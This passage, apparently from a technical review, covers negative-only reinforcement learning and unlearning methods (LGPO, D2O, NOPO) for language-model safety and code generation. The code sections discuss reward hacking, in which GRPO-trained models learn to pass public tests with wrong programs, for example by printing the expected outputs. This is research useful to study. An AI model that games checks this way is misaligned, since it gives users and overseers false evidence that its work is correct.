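
The same change in probability has about 25 times the effect at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) therefore leaves out every answer whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. With this rule, the same training stayed stable.

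Almost half of the tokens the rule left out carried no signal anyway, because they came from groups in which every answer had the same reward. Most of the rest came from wrong answers, with 45% of the total from answers with a negative advantage and only 6% from answers with a positive one. Training still collapsed when Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed only the confident correct answers and kept the confident wrong ones, and also when they discarded the same share of answers at random.

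The optimiser rescales each update, so a token's probability can change even when its gradient is tiny. This weakens the argument that NSR protects basic knowledge because its gradients on confident tokens are tiny. Zhang, Kim and colleagues suggest the rescaling as one reason for the collapse. The other reason they suggest is that penalising a whole answer also penalises the correct steps that the model is confident about.

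LENS and A3PO do nearly the opposite by penalising confident mistakes more heavily, and A3PO beat GRPO in its own tests. The difference between A3PO's and LGPO's results may come from A3PO's extra penalties, which fade during training, or from model size, since A3PO was tested on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and LGPO on models with 1.5 or 3 billion. None of these experiments compares the methods directly.

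LGPO's main benefit is stability. On mathematics, with four updates per batch, GRPO was also stable, and LGPO's average score was only 0.5 points higher on one model and 1.0 point higher on the other. LGPO's advantage was larger on Countdown when the researchers reused each batch for 16 updates. Its reward peaked at 0.78, compared with 0.68 for GRPO. Zhang, Kim and colleagues still expect LGPO to fail with much older data. Its rule removes only answers to which the model assigns very high probability, so it would keep the old, unlikely mistakes that TOPR and μ-GRPO suppress.

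## Training when only rejections are available or reliable

Training has to rely mainly on rejected outputs when developers can identify bad outputs more reliably than good ones. In safety work, they often have reports of harmful replies but no good replies to replace them, and even the answers that raters preferred may be harmful. In programming, a few tests can show that a program is faulty but can't prove that it is correct. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a program can usually confirm a correct answer.

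### Forgetting harmful answers

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, treated safety training as a form of unlearning. The harmful outputs can come from user reports or from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The unlearning loss is

$$\epsilon_1\sum_{\text{harmful}}\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\;-\;\epsilon_2\sum_{\text{harmful}}\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^{\text{rdn}} \mid x)\big]\;+\;\epsilon_3\sum_{\text{normal}}\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

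The $\epsilon_1$ term is gradient ascent on the harmful answers. The $\epsilon_2$ term trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated text $y^{\text{rdn}}$, and the $\epsilon_3$ term keeps its predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

Gradient ascent can make the listed harmful answers unlikely before it stops the model from writing harmful replies. In a test on OPT-1.3B, the loss on those answers had risen to about 60 after 200 batches, but the model still wrote harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it replied to harmful prompts with whitespace. The ordinary prompts also had to have the same format as the harmful ones, or the model could learn to respond to the format instead of the content.

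Yao and colleagues compared their method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B, using harmful questions and answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF data set. They used a classifier to evaluate the replies to 200 prompts of each kind, and a reward model to score answers to ordinary questions. All the gradient ascent runs included the KL term.

| Training | Harmful replies, training prompts | Harmful replies, new prompts | Reward on ordinary questions |
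|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 34% | 38% | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent with random text | 6% | 7% | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | −3.26 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF and produced similar or lower rates of harm. But the unlearned models answered harmful prompts mostly with whitespace or nonsense, and whitespace counts as harmless. Yao and colleagues consider this the best one can expect without examples of good replies. They argue that a developer with few resources should stop harmful answers first, because a single one can destroy a user's trust.

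Performance on ordinary questions fell only slightly for OPT-1.3B, but gradient ascent lowered Llama-2-7B's reward from −3.34 to −4.25. These questions came from TruthfulQA, which also supplied the normal training examples, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on other tasks.

The fixed refusal, "I can't assist it", replaced the random text in the loss and gave the model something sensible to write. It is a preferred output, but it takes no effort to produce and fits every harmful prompt, whereas no single answer fits every maths problem.

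The same method, gradient ascent, also lowered Llama-2-7B's rate of false answers to new misleading questions from 45.5% to 8.5%. Its replies consisted mostly of one repeated character, so the model had learned to recognise misleading questions and stop answering them without learning the facts.

### How strong the anchor has to be

Yao and colleagues chose their KL term by experiment. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derived a similar one. Their target is the reference model with the bad outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last is bad, the target is 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Training that uses only the bad answers maximises

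$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

In the exact derivation, $\beta$ is one divided by the share of the reference model's outputs that are bad, so $\beta = 5$ in the example. Any smaller value makes the objective unbounded, as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 10$, the bad answer would keep a probability of 0.11. The right value differs between prompts, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues tune a single $\beta$ for all of them. They report that the KL term is necessary when training on negative examples but not when training on positive ones.

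NSR worked better without a KL penalty, probably because it keeps sampling from the current policy. The objective above uses answers from the reference model, so without the KL term it would keep lowering their probability after they had become rare.

### The model's own samples in place of preferred answers

Reducing this KL divergence amounts to training on outputs sampled from the reference model. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), introduced in *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), also uses a model's own samples as an anchor. It is designed to avoid training on the preferred answers in safety data, which are often unsafe. In 47% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, both answers are unsafe, and on those pairs DPO trains the model to write one of them.

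In the form used in the experiments, the D2O loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\rho_i-\alpha\,\rho_l\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_l$ is the log-ratio of the answer that people rejected and $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K$ are the log-ratios of $K$ answers that the model wrote itself. Duan and colleagues set $K$ to 11 and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. The loss is then the DPO loss with an average over 11 answers in place of the preferred one. A harmful answer among the 11 gets one eleventh of the upward push, whereas a harmful preferred answer in DPO gets all of it.

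An untrained model's own answers may be as harmful as the rejected one. Duan and colleagues therefore sampled answers with an instruction before each question, such as a request to avoid dangerous or illegal content. They removed these instructions before training.

The D2O experiments used Alpaca-7B and about 14,000 prompts. Two reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with the original Alpaca's, giving priority to harmlessness.

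| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on 14,000 human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on about 300,000 human pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO with the model's samples as preferred answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
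| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the model's samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without the instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, even though DPO used over 20 times as many human pairs. But D2O lowered helpfulness by 1.31 points, which Duan and colleagues call a non-negligible drop. DPO on the same samples lowered it by only 0.02 points. Generating 11 answers per prompt also takes additional compute.

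Without the model's samples, D2O reduces to the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor. D2O did about as well as DPO on 14,000 human pairs, which suggests that the human-preferred answers in those pairs contributed very little. But without the instructions, D2O left the model almost as harmful as before, and more harmful than training with no samples. Much of D2O's success therefore comes from the careful answers the model gave when following the instructions, so the method isn't negative-only, although it needs no human-written or human-preferred answers.

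Duan and colleagues blame the poor result of gradient ascent on catastrophic unlearning. But the model's scores for helpfulness and general knowledge stayed almost the same, which suggests that training had barely changed it. The training may have been too short, since Yao and colleagues had to keep training long after the loss had risen.

On Qwen2-1.5B, D2O lowered harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.29 points. DPO lowered harmfulness only to 4.30. Phi-3-mini, whose developers had already aligned it, had little harmfulness left to reduce. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select better samples for it, harmfulness hardly changed but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Good examples apparently still matter for helpfulness even when rejections are enough for safety.

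Rejections can be unreliable too. A toxicity classifier flagged only 47% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe, compared with 41% of the whole data set. Either the classifier misses a lot of harm or many of the labels are wrong. Duan and colleagues acknowledge they didn't analyse noise in the negative labels.

### Repairing the preferred answers

Several safety methods from 2026 keep preferred answers and try to make them more trustworthy. SafeDPO, which *BSO* (2026) describes, swaps the two answers in a pair when the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, but this can't help when both are unsafe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) is closer to D2O because it samples candidate answers from the current policy. It builds pairs from them using separate reward and harm models. It also ranks short refusals low because they are safe but unhelpful, whereas training only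 on harmful outputs would never discourage them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the preference pairs but adjust how strongly training acts on each answer. They report better safety with competitive general ability. *Suan* (2026) still lists excessive refusals and lower-quality replies among the open challenges of safety training.

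In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues for relying much more heavily on rejections, but reports no new experiments. In Cheng's view, what makes a reply good depends on the user and on many qualities that affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it, and models trained on comparisons learn shortcuts instead, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng argues that errors, by contrast, are separate and can be checked. Each new prohibition rules out some replies and never readmits any, so with enough prohibitions almost any remaining reply should be acceptable.

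Yao and colleagues' models output whitespace, which violates none of the prohibitions on Cheng's list, so they are a counterexample to that last step. Adding a rule against useless replies would require a standard of usefulness, and Cheng concedes that helpfulness may be hard to define through prohibitions. Harm can also depend on context, since a question about a lethal dose could come from a nurse or from someone planning a murder.

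Cheng bases the argument on the philosopher Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample can refute a general claim, but no number of confirming cases can prove it. This asymmetry fits software tests much better than conversation.

### Checks that can prove only failure

A program that fails one valid test is wrong, but one that passes two tests may still fail a third. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this *one-sided verifiability* in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They measured it on answers from Qwen3-4B before training.

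| Data set | Check | Failing answers that are wrong | Passing answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

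The first three are sets of programming problems. CodeContests has an average of 1.9 public tests per problem, compared with 12 in the full set used for evaluation. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and its check does not use the clues. On OlympiadBench, a set of maths problems, the same model rereads the solutions and rejects only those in which it finds a specific error that changes the answer.

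The tests for TACO catch most wrong programs, but most programs that pass are still wrong because correct ones are so rare. In a sample of 1,000 programs, about 62 would be correct, and all 62 would pass. About 113 of the 938 wrong programs would also pass.

One response is to estimate the checker's error rates and correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, keep both rewards and model the rates at which the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. They developed two corrections, and both improved reasoning with artificial and real errors. Xu and colleagues object that estimating these rates requires correct labels, and that wrong answers pass more often as the policy learns to satisfy the partial checks. The errors also need not be random, since a program that prints the expected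 output of the public tests will pass them every time.

### How NOPO uses the failures

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) never directly raises the probability of a passing answer. For each problem, training proceeds as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the checker marks each as passing or failing.
2. The algorithm counts the $c$ passing answers.
3. It applies the NPO loss to each failing answer, so the push weakens as the answer falls below its probability under the original model.
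4. It multiplies the group's loss by the share of answers that passed.

The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{c}{G}\right)^{\gamma}\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{failing}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\rho_i}\big)\right]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the log-ratio of answer $i$. The exponent $\gamma$ is normally 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1.

If two of eight answers pass, each of the six failures has a weight of 0.25, for a total of 1.5. If six pass, each of the two failures has a weight of 0.75, again totaling 1.5. The total is highest, at 2, when half the answers pass. If none pass, the weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, whereas NPO alone would push down all eight answers at full strength. Xu and colleagues argue that when no answer passes, nothing indicates where the removed probability should go. LENS and NGRPO are instead designed to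 learn from such groups.

The weight $c/G$ is also the group's mean reward, which GRPO subtracts as its baseline. At the first update, NOPO therefore penalises failures exactly as Dr. GRPO does, but does not reward answers that pass.

### More problems solved, but fewer on the first attempt

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on each of the five data sets, using only the partial checks for training and full test suites or known answers for evaluation. For Qwen3-4B, average pass@16 was 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO, 50.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 52.9% with NOPO. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 44.9%, 48.3%, 48.8% and 52.1%.

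NOPO scored highest in nine of the ten combinations of model and data set. The exception was Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, where GRPO scored 77.0% and NOPO 76.5%. The model caught only 8.8% of its wrong answers there when it checked its own work, so NOPO had few failures to learn from.

The results look quite different at other numbers of attempts. The next table gives pass@k for Qwen3-4B, in percent.

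| Method | CodeContests, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 | LiveCodeBench, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

GRPO was clearly better than NOPO on the first attempt, even though GRPO had rewarded wrong programs along with correct ones. NOPO gained less than two points on CodeContests and fell slightly below the untrained model on LiveCodeBench. On CodeContests, the two were almost level at four attempts, and NOPO led from eight onward.

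A user who wants a single program would do better with GRPO on these two data sets. NOPO's advantage depends on picking out a correct program from many attempts. Pass@k doesn't measure whether the user can do this, and it is difficult in the situation NOPO is meant for, where the available tests can't confirm that a program is correct.

The gains at large $k$ are still substantial. With 512 attempts, the model trained with NOPO solved 160 of the 239 CodeContests problems, compared with 122 before training. It failed on only two problems that the original model had solved. Lucky guesses are less likely than on AIME because a program has to pass the full set of tests.

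These models were trained and tested on the same problems, though they did not see the hidden tests during training. Results on other problems are therefore more informative. Training on CodeContests with NOPO gave an average pass@16 of 29.5% on three other programming data sets, compared with 23.7% before training, 23.3% with GRPO and 27.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE.

Long training is still risky with NOPO. Xu and colleagues warn that entropy may diverge in any method dominated by negative updates. They limited training to 150 steps and, when entropy diverged, evaluated the last checkpoint saved beforehand.

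### Whether avoiding false passes explains the gain

For Qwen3-4B, NOPO beat GRPO by 6.7 points on CodeContests, where 20.7% of passing answers were wrong, and by 3.6 points on TACO, where 64.5% were. If NOPO does better because it doesn't reward wrong answers that pass, its advantage should have been larger on TACO. NSR had already beaten GRPO at 16 attempts on MATH, where the checks were much more reliable, so part of NOPO's gain may come from preserving variety. Training all the methods on the full test suites as well would help separate the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues report no such comparison.

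The evidence about false passes is more direct. After NOPO training on CodeContests, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6%. Under GRPO this share rose, which would be expected if the model were learning to pass the public tests without solving the problem.

NOPO can still make wrong programs that pass more likely, because when failing answers lose probability overall, passing answers gain it. But NOPO spreads this gain over many answers, whereas GRPO directly raises the probability of the particular wrong program that passed.

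### Is NOPO still negative-only?

NOPO is negative-only in the sense that every term in its loss lowers the probability of a failing answer, but it also requires the number of answers that passed. Xu and colleagues tested how much this number matters by training Qwen3-4B on TACO and measuring pass@16 on TACO and three other programming data sets.

| Method | TACO | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
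| NSR | 18.4% | 38.7% |
| NPO loss without the pass count (γ = 0) | 17.8% | 38.5% |
| NOPO, γ = 0.5 | 19.3% | 39.6% |
| NOPO, γ = 1 | 19.5% | 41.4% |
| NOPO, γ = 2 | 18.7% | 39.6% |

The NPO loss alone did no better than NSR, so the fading of its push against rejected outputs seems to have added little in these short runs. The improvement came from adding the pass count to the NPO loss, which raised Qwen3-8B's average over all five data sets from 49.4% to 52.1%. Xu and colleagues didn't try combining the pass count with NSR's simpler loss, and that might have worked equally well.

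Using the count of passing programs lets the checker's mistakes affect training again, but only to a limited extent. If both passing programs in a group of eight are wrong, the six failures get a weight of 0.25 instead of the zero a perfect checker would give them. NOPO would then train on a problem that the model may be unable to solve. The six programs it penalises would still be wrong, since a valid test doesn't fail a correct program. There is no such guarantee when a model checks its own work, and on OlympiadBench about 4% of the answers that Qwen3-4B rejected were correct.
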